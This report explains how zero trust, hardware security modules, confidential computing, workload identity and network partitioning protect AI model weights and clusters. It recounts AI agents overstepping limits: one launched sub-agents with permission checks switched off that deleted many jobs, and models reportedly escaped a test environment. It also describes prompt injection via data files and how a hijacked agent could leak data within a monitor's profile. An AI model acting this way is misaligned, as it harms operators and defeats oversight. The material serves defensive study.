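# Zero-trust architecture and hardware security modules for AI training and inference infrastructure

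## The assets, the attackers and the basic terms

Zero-trust architecture is a way of designing computer systems so that they never trust a request merely because of where on the network it comes from. Every person, program and machine must prove its identity for each resource it requests, and a written policy determines whether it gets access. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally, so that the keys never leave it in readable form. Companies first built zero-trust networks to protect office applications, and banks and certificate authorities have long kept their most important keys in HSMs. Developers of large AI models now use both to protect the clusters of accelerators (graphics processors, or GPUs, and similar chips) on which they train models and answer users' requests.

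HSM protection is hard to extend to AI models because an HSM can sign a payment without revealing its key, but nobody can run a large model inside one. To use the model, its owner has to copy it in readable form into the memory of many machines, and most of the security engineering goes into limiting who and what can reach those copies.

### What is worth stealing or altering

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever copies the weights can run the model, free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on this asset, largely for an economic reason. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a stolen model would cost a thief less than half a cent per thousand tokens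 (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those prices are two years old, but the gap between them makes the theft worthwhile. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked irreversibly.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the training state. Training software writes checkpoints repeatedly so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, and there are many more of them.

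Training data and training code are harder to protect. Much of the data comes from public sources or commercial sellers. The code embodies what Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training cheaper or models better. They report that these techniques halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But no key or access policy can stop an engineer from remembering an insight and using it elsewhere. The remaining asset is user prompts, which contain whatever customers typed. An operator who logs prompts to detect abuse creates a second store of them.

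An attacker may also want to alter these assets rather than steal them. Poisoned training data can corrupt a model, and someone with write access to the weights can replace the model without customers knowing. RAND's study covers only theft, so a high score on its scale doesn't show that a system resists tampering.

### The four zones of an AI data centre

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, drew the nearest thing to an official map of these facilities. Their text is a draft Special Publication (SP 800-239) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for US federal agencies. They divide the computing environment into four zones:

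- The computing zone contains the accelerators. Scale-up links such as NVLink join accelerators within a server or rack, and scale-out networks such as InfiniBand join the racks.
- The data storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and finished models, on anything from a server's local disk to an object store of many petabytes.
- The access zone authenticates users and administrators and moves data in and out. An AI gateway in this zone receives requests for the model, filters and logs them, and routes them to a server.
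- The management zone is where administrators configure machines, schedule jobs and manage identities. Logging and intrusion detection belong here as well.

Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's existing four-zone scheme for scientific supercomputers and ask how AI data centres differ. AI data centres pack accelerators more densely, use many more kinds of them and attach very fast memory to each chip. They also calculate with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, where a physics simulation uses 64 bits. Shorter numbers make weight files smaller, so a thief can move them faster. The software is a fast-changing mix of open-source and proprietary libraries, often run under Kubernetes, a system for scheduling containers, while supercomputers more often use the scheduler Slurm.

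The difference that matters most for security is in the access zone. A supercomputer serves researchers with accounts, while a commercial AI service continuously answers requests from unknown users, fetches documents from outside systems as it answers, and may give AI agents access to tools and data. Guo and Tomlinson therefore assign more work to the gateway and to monitoring than a supercomputer needs.

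They then go through fourteen threats and challenges. Three of these need no attacker: the sheer scale of the clusters, the burden of compliance and audit logging, and silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns wrong sums. The other eleven are:

- theft and poisoning of data and models
- escape from containers and virtual machines
- denial of service
- attacks through prompts, including the copying of a model by mass querying
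- compromised suppliers of hardware, software, data or models
- tenants who share machines
- insiders, among whom Guo and Tomlinson include AI agents
- a growing attack surface and AI-powered attacks
- the links between data centres that train one model together
- firmware
- flaws in the accelerators themselves

Firmware sits underneath most other defences. Each server carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server, change how it boots and update its firmware. An attacker who takes over the BMC can remain on the server through a complete reinstallation of the operating system, and security software running in that operating system may never detect the attack.

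The draft is more an inventory than a standard. Guo and Tomlinson do not rank the threats, they cover zero trust and hardware security in about a page total, and they leave buildings, power, cooling and personnel to a parallel project. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026, and news coverage up to early October shows no later version. Private companies do not have to follow the draft, but *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, points out that earlier NIST publications began as guidance and ended up in federal contracts.

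### One model's path through the zones

An example model has one trillion weights at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total. Its training data arrives through the access zone and goes into object storage, and software then splits it into tokens. No weights exist at this stage, so the danger is that someone reads or alters the data.

Training then puts the weights into the memory of thousands of accelerators, where they stay unencrypted for the whole run because chips need readable numbers to calculate with. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow for training. At each step, the accelerators exchange updates over the scale-up and scale-out links, usually also unencrypted.

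Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware fails every day, and sometimes every hour, on the largest clusters. A training job must therefore save its state often, in a file or set of files called a checkpoint. A checkpoint is much bigger than the weights alone. A common training method keeps three more four-byte numbers for each weight, which adds 12 terabytes and brings the checkpoint to 14. The checkpoint typically passes through the server's ordinary memory, and perhaps a local disk, before reaching the storage zone, and it stays readable until some program along the way encrypts it. A ninety-day run that saves every three hours writes 720 checkpoints, and each one that isn't deleted is another copy to guard.

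After training, researchers load the model again to test and fine-tune it on machines where people run experimental code with broad permissions. The model is then deployed to customers. Suppose the developer reduces each weight to one byte, so that a full copy takes 1 terabyte and fits across a small group of accelerators. A service with a thousand such groups has a thousand complete copies in use at once. On an ordinary server, each copy is encrypted on disk but readable in main memory while it loads and in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs. Users' prompts are also readable in the same memory, and the next tenant may find remnants if the operator does not clear it properly.

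Encrypting stored files therefore protects the model on disk and does nothing for the copies in use.

### The attackers

How much protection those copies need depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the full class definitions.

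| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Level that should stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own attack tools | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets | SL2: likely thwarts most such efforts |
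| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, state resources | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4: likely thwarts most such operations |
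| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

The wording deliberately weakens from "likely" to "could plausibly" at the bottom of the table. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The line between SL2 and SL3 matters at least as much in practice, because SL2 does not cover insider threats. A developer at SL2 cannot claim to be safe from its own staff, or from an outsider who has convincingly taken over an employee's account.

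RAND also lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, bugged equipment and military takeover. Strong defenses against one category do not make up for weak defenses against another. Even a perfect login system does not protect the weights if a less secure copy is on a test server. Probably only the two strongest classes of attacker, OC4 and OC5, can use eight of the vectors.

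These ratings are expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and chose scores near the middle of their opinions. The experts largely agreed about weak attackers but disagreed about strong ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everybody, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The attacker classes are probably also dated, because they are defined by people and dollars. If AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers, as Guo and Tomlinson write, $10,000 buys a more dangerous attack in 2026 than it did in 2024.

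RAND's benchmarks call for some degree of zero trust at every level, and for hardware that protects weights in use from SL4 upwards.

### Zero trust, from slogan to architecture

Companies used to defend a network at its edge. A firewall kept strangers out, and machines inside largely trusted one another. In 2010 John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, criticized this design in a paper called *No More Chewy Centers*. He argued that such a network has a hard shell and a soft center, so an intruder who gets through the firewall meets little further resistance. He proposed that security teams treat internal traffic with the same suspicion as traffic from the internet.

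In Operation Aurora, attackers used targeted phishing to reach trade secrets at Google and other American companies. Google responded with BeyondCorp, which Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer of Google described publicly in 2014. BeyondCorp removed the privileged internal network. Employees reach internal applications the same way from the office or a café, through a proxy that checks both the person's identity and whether the laptop is known and properly maintained.

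NIST turned the idea into a general architecture in SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*, in August 2020. Its core is a division of labour. The policy enforcement point sits in the path of every request and either lets it through or blocks it. The policy decision point sits elsewhere and works out the answer. Suppose a training job wants to read last night's checkpoint:

1. The job presents its workload identity, a short-lived cryptographic credential issued to a running program, to the enforcement point in front of the storage system.
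2. The enforcement point holds the request and forwards the details to the decision point.
3. The decision point checks the credential, the state of the machine, the policy for that checkpoint and any current warnings, such as a report that someone has compromised the machine.
4. If the answer is yes, the decision point tells the enforcement point to open a session for this job and this resource only. It can close the session again if conditions change.

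The job's network address never counts as proof of anything. The design instead places trust in the decision point, and NIST lists subversion of that component among the threats to the design. Some trust also remains behind each enforcement point, in what SP 800-207 calls an implicit trust zone, which designers should make as small as they can. In AI training that zone tends to be large, because the accelerators in one job read and write each other's memory too fast for a policy check on every exchange.

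For most components, zero trust prevents an attacker who has compromised one of them from stealing the model. It doesn't if the component is a serving machine with a readable copy of the weights in its memory. Guo and Tomlinson therefore go too far in SP 800-239 when they write that zero trust prevents theft of the model even after one component has been compromised.

### Hardware security modules, trusted execution environments and the security operations centre

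Access policy does not help against a thief who carries off a disk or copies a backup, since neither act passes through an enforcement point. Encryption does help, but the thief can then target the key, and a key in an ordinary file is far easier to take than 2 terabytes of weights. An HSM keeps the key inside a separate device. Programs send it requests to decrypt or sign something, and it returns the result. Even an administrator with full control of the surrounding servers cannot copy the key, although he may be able to misuse it while he has access. Terabytes of weights are too much data to pass through an HSM, so in practice it protects the small keys that decrypt other keys. It does not protect the weights once they are decrypted.

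A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes over at that point. It is a part of a processor whose memory the hardware shields from the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and administrators. Running workloads this way is called confidential computing. It is used together with attestation. As the machine starts, the chip computes fingerprints of the firmware and software it loads, and signs a report of them with a key that the manufacturer built into it. A remote system releases the key to the weights only if the report matches the values it expects. An altered boot program would change the fingerprint, so attestation also addresses the firmware attacks that access policies miss. Attestation proves which software is running, but a correctly attested program with a bug can still expose the weights to an attacker. Everyone involved also has to trust the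 chip's manufacturer.

The security operations centre (SOC) is the team, with its systems, that deals with misuse that passes every automatic check. A researcher with valid credentials and an approved machine may read a checkpoint for her work or to sell it, and the decision point receives the same request in both cases. The SOC collects logs from all four zones, looks for patterns such as a person reading ten checkpoints in a night when she usually reads one, and directs the response. Its weakness is that it generally detects an attack after the attack has begun. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a recent NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can react.

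### OpenAI's six proposals of 2024

A leading developer made an early public case for combining these measures in May 2024. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) starts from the difficulty described above, that weights must be decrypted and online to be useful, and proposes six measures:

1. Trusted computing for accelerators, so that GPUs can attest to their state and only authorised GPUs can decrypt the weights.
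2. Isolation of networks and tenants, including the ability to run sensitive workloads offline.
3. Better physical and operational security, with research into remote "kill switches".
4. Audit and compliance programmes specific to AI.
5. AI for cyber defence.
6. Redundant controls, and continued research into how to break them.

The first has advanced furthest. In 2024 OpenAI described confidential computing on GPUs as only just reaching the market. By late 2025, in a survey that VentureBeat cites, 18% of organisations had some kind of confidential computing in production and 57% were running pilots, though 84% reported difficulty validating attestations. The survey does not show how many organisations protect AI models this way. Apple, Google and Meta already run private AI services on this principle, according to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Its author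 only guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are building the same.

OpenAI followed up on isolation in June 2024 by describing its research clusters. Maginative's summary, *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, mentions central identities, role-based access, segregated networks and key management services, all established cloud practices. The kill switches still seem to be only a proposal. In TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, asks for them to be built into AI clusters.

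Standards have developed slowly. NIST issued a preliminary profile for AI cybersecurity in December 2025 and SP 800-239 in July 2026. In SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centre security still lacks established standards. The proposals on AI for defence and on research have no defined end point against which to measure progress, although OpenAI said in 2024 that it was already using its models to analyse security logs.

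Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the programme OpenAI has carried out on its own systems. In an undated statement for its OpenAI for Countries initiative, OpenAI claims "hardware-backed security, zero-trust architecture, and strong cryptographic safeguards" for its models. It does not explain which machines these measures cover, or whether all unauthorised GPUs are in fact unable to read its weights.

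## Controlling access by people, jobs and AI agents

A policy decision point must identify the requester before it can answer a request. In an AI cluster, the requester may be a person, a program such as a training job, or an AI agent that a person has given a task. Programs need a different way to prove their identity than people do, because a training job that restarts at night on a machine it has never used before can't touch a security key or explain its request to a colleague.

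### People: login, device and time limits

Phishing defeats most login methods because a fake login page can collect whatever the user types, including a six-digit code from her phone, and pass it to the real page within seconds. A hardware security key prevents this. When the user registers the device with a site, it creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site alone. At each login the site sends a random number, the browser adds the domain name it is connected to, and the device signs both. On a fake page the domain is wrong, so the attacker gets either no signature or one that the real site rejects.

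The login then produces a session token, and a thief who copies the token does not need the security key. Device checks make a copied token less useful. The company gives each laptop a certificate whose private key cannot leave the laptop's security chip, and management software reports whether the disk is encrypted and the system is up to date. The decision point checks the certificate and the report before it grants access.

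Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists several controls of this kind. Only approved, company-managed devices can authenticate to systems that contain weights, and employees' devices run only pre-approved software. Privileged cloud identities must authenticate again every hour. Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. This restriction is consistent with zero trust because being in an approved location is never enough to gain access.

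None of this stops malware on the approved laptop, which can act while the real user is logged in. Limiting how long permissions last reduces the access that malware can use. Suppose 50 researchers each need the weights for two hours a week. If they all hold permanent permission, an attacker who takes over any of their accounts can read the weights at any hour. If each researcher instead gets a two-hour grant when she needs it, on average 0.6 accounts hold permission at a given moment (50 × 2 ÷ 168). An attacker can still wait for a grant or request one in the researcher's name.

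### Approval by a second person

Anthropic's *Frontier model security*, a post from July 2023, urged AI developers to adopt a rule already common at large technology companies. Nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for it, for a limited time and with a business reason. Anthropic argued that even a young laboratory could manage this. By May 2025, when Anthropic reported on the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), it had automated the rule for model weights:

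1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key.
2. She gives a justification.
3. A second person authorises the request at the time she makes it.
4. The permission expires automatically.

When access requires a second person's approval, an attacker who has taken over one account must also take over the approver's account or deceive the approver. But the approver judges only the request, so a researcher who gets two hours to debug a failed run can use the time to copy files. In a stricter version, the second person reads the code and commands before they run, which catches more misuse but slows down all work that touches the weights. HSMs can apply a similar rule to keys by refusing an operation until several custodians have presented their credentials.

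Anthropic does not claim that approval stops a determined employee. Its 2025 and 2026 reports both exclude "sophisticated insiders" from ASL-3. The term covers staff with permanent access to the machines that handle the weights and staff entitled to request temporary access, so it includes everyone who can use the approval system. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop both criminal groups and employees with sensitive access. ASL-3, as Anthropic describes it, covers the criminal groups but not the most dangerous insiders. In the 2026 report, Anthropic redacted a footnote to the entry on second-person approval, so outsiders cannot see what it adds or qualifies.

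### What two laboratories have described

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes how the company combined these controls as of June 2024, and its setup may have changed since. OpenAI's clusters ran Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, assessed the risk of each new session and flagged unusual logins. Kubernetes roles limited what each workload could do, and admission policies restricted containers' privileges and network access.

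OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to handle people's access requests, which sends each request to the approvers named in the resource's policy. Storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person, and grants for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them. Researchers who can't find the right narrow role often ask for a broad one, so OpenAI connected GPT-4 to the service. When a researcher searched for a resource, the model suggested a specific role, and people checked the suggestion. Changes to the infrastructure's code also needed several approvals, since someone who can rewrite an access policy can give themselves access. OpenAI allowed exceptions, with other controls to compensate, and withheld the details of how it detects intruders.

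Both OpenAI and Anthropic tightened access again in 2026. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) in August, after its models had escaped from a test environment. By then, OpenAI had removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs hold permanently. This is consistent with the 2024 design, which called for permissions to expire only on sensitive resources, but it shows that permanent permissions evidently remained two years later.

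Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar clean-up that began in April. The company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, retired shared internal services, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. Verification between services is a basic part of zero trust, and Anthropic apparently did not have it everywhere before 2026. The company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Neither company has published how many accounts still have standing access.

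### Programs: identity without a stored password

If a training job proves its identity with a password, something has to deliver that password securely. Many teams don't solve this problem and instead put a long-lived key in a configuration file.

Workload identity avoids the stored secret, because the platform that runs the program vouches for it. The usual standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone). *AIP* (2026), a paper that proposes a different identity scheme for AI agents, names Uber, Stripe and Netflix as companies that run SPIFFE in production. Each program gets a structured name, such as /training/run-42 within the organisation's own domain, and a short-lived credential that carries the name. The credential is either a signed token or an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes how SPIRE, the reference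 software for SPIFFE, issues these credentials. With some practical detail added, the steps are:

1. A SPIRE server issues certificates for the organisation. A helper program runs on every machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.)
2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for instance with a key in the machine's security chip.
3. A job starts and asks the helper for an identity. It presents no password. Anything on the machine can use this interface, so the helper serves only programs on its own machine.
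4. The helper asks the operating system, the container software and Kubernetes what the calling program is and how it came to run there. It compares the answers with a list of registered workloads.
5. If they match, the job gets its credential, and the helper replaces it before it expires.

The fourth step is the weak point because an attacker who controls the operating system can falsify the answers and collect the identity of any job that the server allows on that machine. If the operator ties each job to particular machines, the attacker can collect only the identities of jobs assigned to the compromised machine.

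Programs then use their certificates in mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, which encrypts traffic to most websites, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides present one and sign part of the exchange with their private keys, so a copied certificate can't be used without its key. Each side then knows the other's name, but not what the other is allowed to do. *Federating Trust Perimeters* states that SPIFFE "strictly solves authentication", so a separate policy must specify whether run-42 may read a dataset.

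Short lifetimes limit the value of a stolen credential. A one-year key stolen at a random moment works for another six months on average, compared with thirty minutes for a one-hour token. This helps a great deal with tokens that leak into logs and old backups, but much less against a thief already inside the cluster, who could read the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example in 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or in less than three at 100. A connection can also stay open after the certificate used to establish it expires, unless the server checks again.

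### First trace: a training job

Suppose run-42 has to read one dataset, called web-text-7, and save its checkpoints in one location.

1. A researcher logs in with her security key on a managed laptop and submits the job. Kubernetes checks that her role lets her launch jobs under the name run-42. An admission policy rejects the container if it demands administrator rights on the machine.
2. The scheduler places the job on its machines. On each one, SPIRE's helper identifies the program and gives it a one-hour certificate in the name of run-42.
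3. The job opens a mutual TLS connection to the enforcement point in front of the object store and asks to read web-text-7.
4. The decision point finds a rule that lets run-42 read this dataset. The enforcement point keeps that answer for five minutes, because asking again for each of millions of files would slow the training. An administrator who withdraws the permission may therefore wait up to five minutes for the change to take effect.
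5. Three hours later, the job saves its first checkpoint. A second rule lets it create new files in its own location but not overwrite or delete old ones, so an attacker who hijacks the job can't destroy earlier checkpoints.
6. If the job asks for another run's checkpoints, the enforcement point refuses and logs the attempt. Training jobs have no reason to explore, so even one refusal deserves a look.
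7. When the run ends, the operator removes run-42 from the list of workloads. SPIRE stops renewing its certificates, and the last one expires within the hour.

A job that can write checkpoints but not read them cannot resume after a crash, and on the largest clusters something fails every day. The policy therefore needs a third rule, which lets run-42 read its own latest checkpoint. This adds little exposure, since the job already has the current weights in memory. But run-42's identity covers everything in its container, so if the researcher has imported a malicious library, that library has all of the job's permissions. It can read this model, though it can't reach other runs.

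### Second trace: a user's request

A request to a deployed model involves more than one identity, because the customer's permissions must accompany it through several of the provider's programs. For example, a customer's program might ask a hosted model to summarise a document that the customer keeps with the provider.

| Hop | What the caller presents | What the receiver checks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's program to the provider's token service | An identity token from the customer's own cloud | Signature, expiry and whether the customer registered this program; it then issues a short-lived access token |
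| Customer's program to the AI gateway | The access token | Expiry, permitted models and usage limits, then the content of the prompt |
| Gateway to model server | The gateway's certificate, plus a signed statement of the customer and the model | That the caller is the gateway, and that the statement is fresh and names this model |
| Model server to document store | The server's certificate, plus a new token for reading this one document | That both are valid and the document belongs to this customer |
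| Model server to weight storage, at start-up only | The server's own certificate | That this server may load this model; customers' tokens never work here |

The first hop replaces the API key that customers would otherwise store in a file. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* documents a working version, in which a program on Azure's Kubernetes service exchanges its service account token for a short-lived OpenAI access token.

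The signed statement and the narrow token matter because the gateway and the model server act for thousands of customers. If the document store checked only the server's certificate, one customer could trick the model into fetching another customer's files, and the request would pass the check because it came from a trusted server.

### Where credentials go wrong

Both traces assume that nobody has taken a shortcut, and usually somebody has.

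Researchers work in notebooks, files that mix code with its output. A key pasted into a notebook goes with it into shared folders, code repositories and backups. Scanners can find such keys by their format. If they miss one, the sign of a leak is the key's use on a machine where it has never appeared before. Silverfort's *Skipping the lock*, a security vendor's blog post, describes a related weakness in the coding tool Claude Code, which stores a long-lived token in a file on the developer's machine. A program that reads the token once gains lasting access to the account. Silverfort recommends an alert whenever a program other than Claude Code opens the file.

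A fast response doesn't help much if nobody notices the theft. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw in a platform to obtain an API key in April 2026. The key gave them access to models, but not to weights, and they could access one of Anthropic's restricted models for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of the exposure came before the company knew.

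When several teams run their jobs under one service account, the logs show which account acted but not which job. Nobody dares to disable the account because nobody knows what would stop working. An account active in several unrelated projects at once is probably shared.

Comparing what an identity may do with what it has done in, say, the past ninety days reveals over-broad storage roles. A role that can read every storage location but has used only two is far too broad, and the risk is that any small flaw becomes a large one. KodeKloud's *Azure OpenAI security*, a training company's tutorial, gives the example of CVE-2025-53767, a flaw that let attackers trick the Azure OpenAI service into returning access tokens for its own identity. If that identity had owner rights over a whole subscription, KodeKloud warns, the attacker could take over the customer's entire cloud organisation.

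Emergency accounts let someone get in when the identity system fails. They bypass the usual login and often the second approver, so every use should raise an immediate alarm. A login without a declared incident is a sign of abuse. Administrators should also check for emergency passwords that haven't been changed since they were last used.

### AI agents with valid credentials

An AI agent can pass all these checks and still do damage. In another incident from Anthropic's August report, recounted by rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led it to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* calls an agent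 that drifts from its user's intent "indistinguishable from an insider attack". In 2026, agents in security tests also reached the systems of outside companies.

If the agent had held its own credential, with permission to delete only jobs it had started, the deletion request would have been refused. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes this kind of arrangement. Each agent session gets a SPIFFE certificate that identifies the agent, along with separate short-lived tokens that each permit one class of action. The tokens are tied to a measurement of the trusted execution environment so that a compromised host cannot reuse them.

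Standards for agent identity are unfinished. *AIP* points out that a SPIFFE identity doesn't carry over between the protocol an agent uses to call tools and the one it uses to talk to other agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force had received four drafts on agent identity by early 2026. In one, the authorisation section was only a placeholder. Another ties an agent's identity to its owner's but doesn't handle delegation from one agent to a second and then to a third.

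An agent with a narrow credential can still misuse the access its task requires. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on supercomputers. In the attacks it considers, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a data file. The instructions may arrive through shared storage, a temporary folder on a multi-user machine, or a compromised tool. The agent already has its user's permissions, and it can send data out inside the encrypted requests it makes to its language model. Two hijacked agents can also work together, with one leaving data where the other picks it up.

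The defence, called AEGIS, checks behaviour as well as identity:

1. Before the agent starts, a signed profile sets out which files, network addresses and tools its task needs, and how much data it may move. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number in the scheduler, Slurm.
2. On each machine, a probe inside the Linux kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to or sends data over the network, or starts programs.
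3. Every second, a collector signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the summary with the profile. It also looks for one agent reading from a location where another has recently written.
5. Depending on the severity, AEGIS slows the job, removes its file access, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation. It relies on the machine's operating system to report accurately, unlike the hardware attestation that confirms which software a machine has loaded.

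On a single 256-core machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in all three trials, typically after half a second. In a separate set of simulated attacks, conventional data-loss prevention, file auditing and strict sandboxing each detected two of the four, and analyzing each agent separately detected none. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. The probe added more overhead. In a worst-case test, opening files took 24% longer and reading them took 28% longer. In simulations with 500 agents, the overall overhead was about 4%.

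The half-second detection time mostly reflects the test set-up, because the team launched each attack midway through a one-second reporting interval. With ten-second intervals, detection took five seconds. At most 519 bytes escaped in the typical trial, but for three of the four attacks the amount that escaped equals the whole payload in the simulated version, so all the stolen data had apparently gone before the alarm. At 10 gigabits per second, an attacker could send 625 megabytes in half a second. The measured time also excludes the time Slurm then takes to stop the job.

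Two other results look weaker than they first appear. AEGIS detected the simulated attack through a compromised tool only when the team switched on a list of known attack patterns, which is off by default. It also raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but if those actions are representative, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, a busy agent, which may take thousands of actions a day, would trigger many false alarms.

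Li and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes a trustworthy kernel and scheduler, and that a central verifier may not scale to thousands of machines. They also acknowledge that AEGIS's protection depends on the quality of the profile, and recommend that people review any profile drafted by another model. They did not test an attacker who knows the profile and stays within it. For example, an agent that summarises confidential files needs permission both to read them and to send text to its language model. If its profile allows 10 megabytes of prompts a day, a hijacked agent can leak up to that much each day without breaking a rule.

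## Dividing the networks and limiting outbound traffic

Most of the data in a GPU cluster moves directly between accelerators and never passes through an enforcement point. The operator therefore has to decide which machines can reach each other and how fast data can leave the facility.

A large cluster usually has five networks, and operators can currently apply zero trust much more fully to some than to others.

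| Network | What it carries | Authentication | Filtering | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up (NVLink and similar) | Weights and partial results within a server or rack | Accelerators can attest at start-up; nothing checks the identity behind each memory access | By group of accelerators | Only on recent hardware |
| Scale-out (InfiniBand or fast Ethernet) | Updates between racks | By machine, when it joins | By machine or partition | Possible on Ethernet with suitable cards; not built into InfiniBand |
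| Storage | Training data, checkpoints, finished models | Workload identity on each request | By file or object | TLS, unless the storage uses the scale-out methods |
| Management | Administrators' logins, BMC commands, firmware | Certificates and security keys, where the BMC supports them | Ordinary firewalls | TLS or similar |
| Internet-facing | Users' requests, answers, software downloads | Tokens and certificates | A gateway can inspect and limit everything | TLS |

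Storage, management and internet traffic can all pass through enforcement points like the one in front of run-42's object store, but scale-up and scale-out traffic can't. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST's SP 800-53, found that these standards rely on inspection points that don't exist in the networks between accelerators.

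### Why firewalls miss the traffic between accelerators

Ordinary network traffic passes through the operating system of both the sending and the receiving machine, so a firewall or monitoring program there can read it, count it and block it. Scale-out networks avoid that delay with remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving its operating system. *RDMACell* (2026), a paper on balancing RDMA traffic, describes the sender's side. With the receiver's side added, a transfer works like this:

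1. A program registers a stretch of memory with its network card. The operating system takes part in this step.
2. The program places a work request in a queue on the card, saying which data to send and where.
3. The card reads the data straight from memory and transmits it.
4. The receiving card checks a key and writes the data into its own machine's memory. That machine's processor does nothing.
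5. The sending card can then post a notice that the transfer is complete.

In GPU clusters, RDMA often transfers data directly between the GPUs' own memory, so weights can move from one GPU to another without entering main memory. Security software in the operating system may detect the connection being set up, but not the transfers that follow. The kernel probe in AEGIS would at best record that an agent had set up an RDMA connection, and would not detect even a terabyte sent over it.

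A separate firewall in the network would have too much data to inspect. A server with eight 400-gigabit network cards can send 3.2 terabits a second, and a cluster has thousands of servers. Bandwidth within a rack is even higher. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has a total NVLink bandwidth of 260 terabytes a second, enough to move a 1-terabyte model in about four milliseconds.

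Ordinary firewalls cannot read traffic on InfiniBand scale-out networks because InfiniBand uses its own packet format. The main alternative, RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), wraps the same traffic in standard internet packets from its second version onwards, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains. Ethernet switches can therefore filter RoCE by address, but this filtering cannot determine whether a program should be reading the memory it requests.

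### What partition keys and memory keys guarantee

An InfiniBand operator can divide the network with partition keys, which are 16-bit numbers carried in each packet's header. Central software called the subnet manager sets which keys each card and switch port accepts, and the port drops packets with any other key. One bit of the key marks a machine as a full or limited member of the partition. Limited members can communicate with full members but not with each other, so two jobs can share a storage server without being able to reach each other.

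Partitioning confines a misconfigured machine to its assigned partitions, much as virtual networks do on Ethernet. It does not protect against eavesdropping, because every packet is sent unencrypted, including its partition key. The key also does not prove which program sent the packet. Operators should also have the switches enforce the partitions, because an attacker with full control of a server may tamper with its network card. An attacker who takes over the subnet manager can change every partition.

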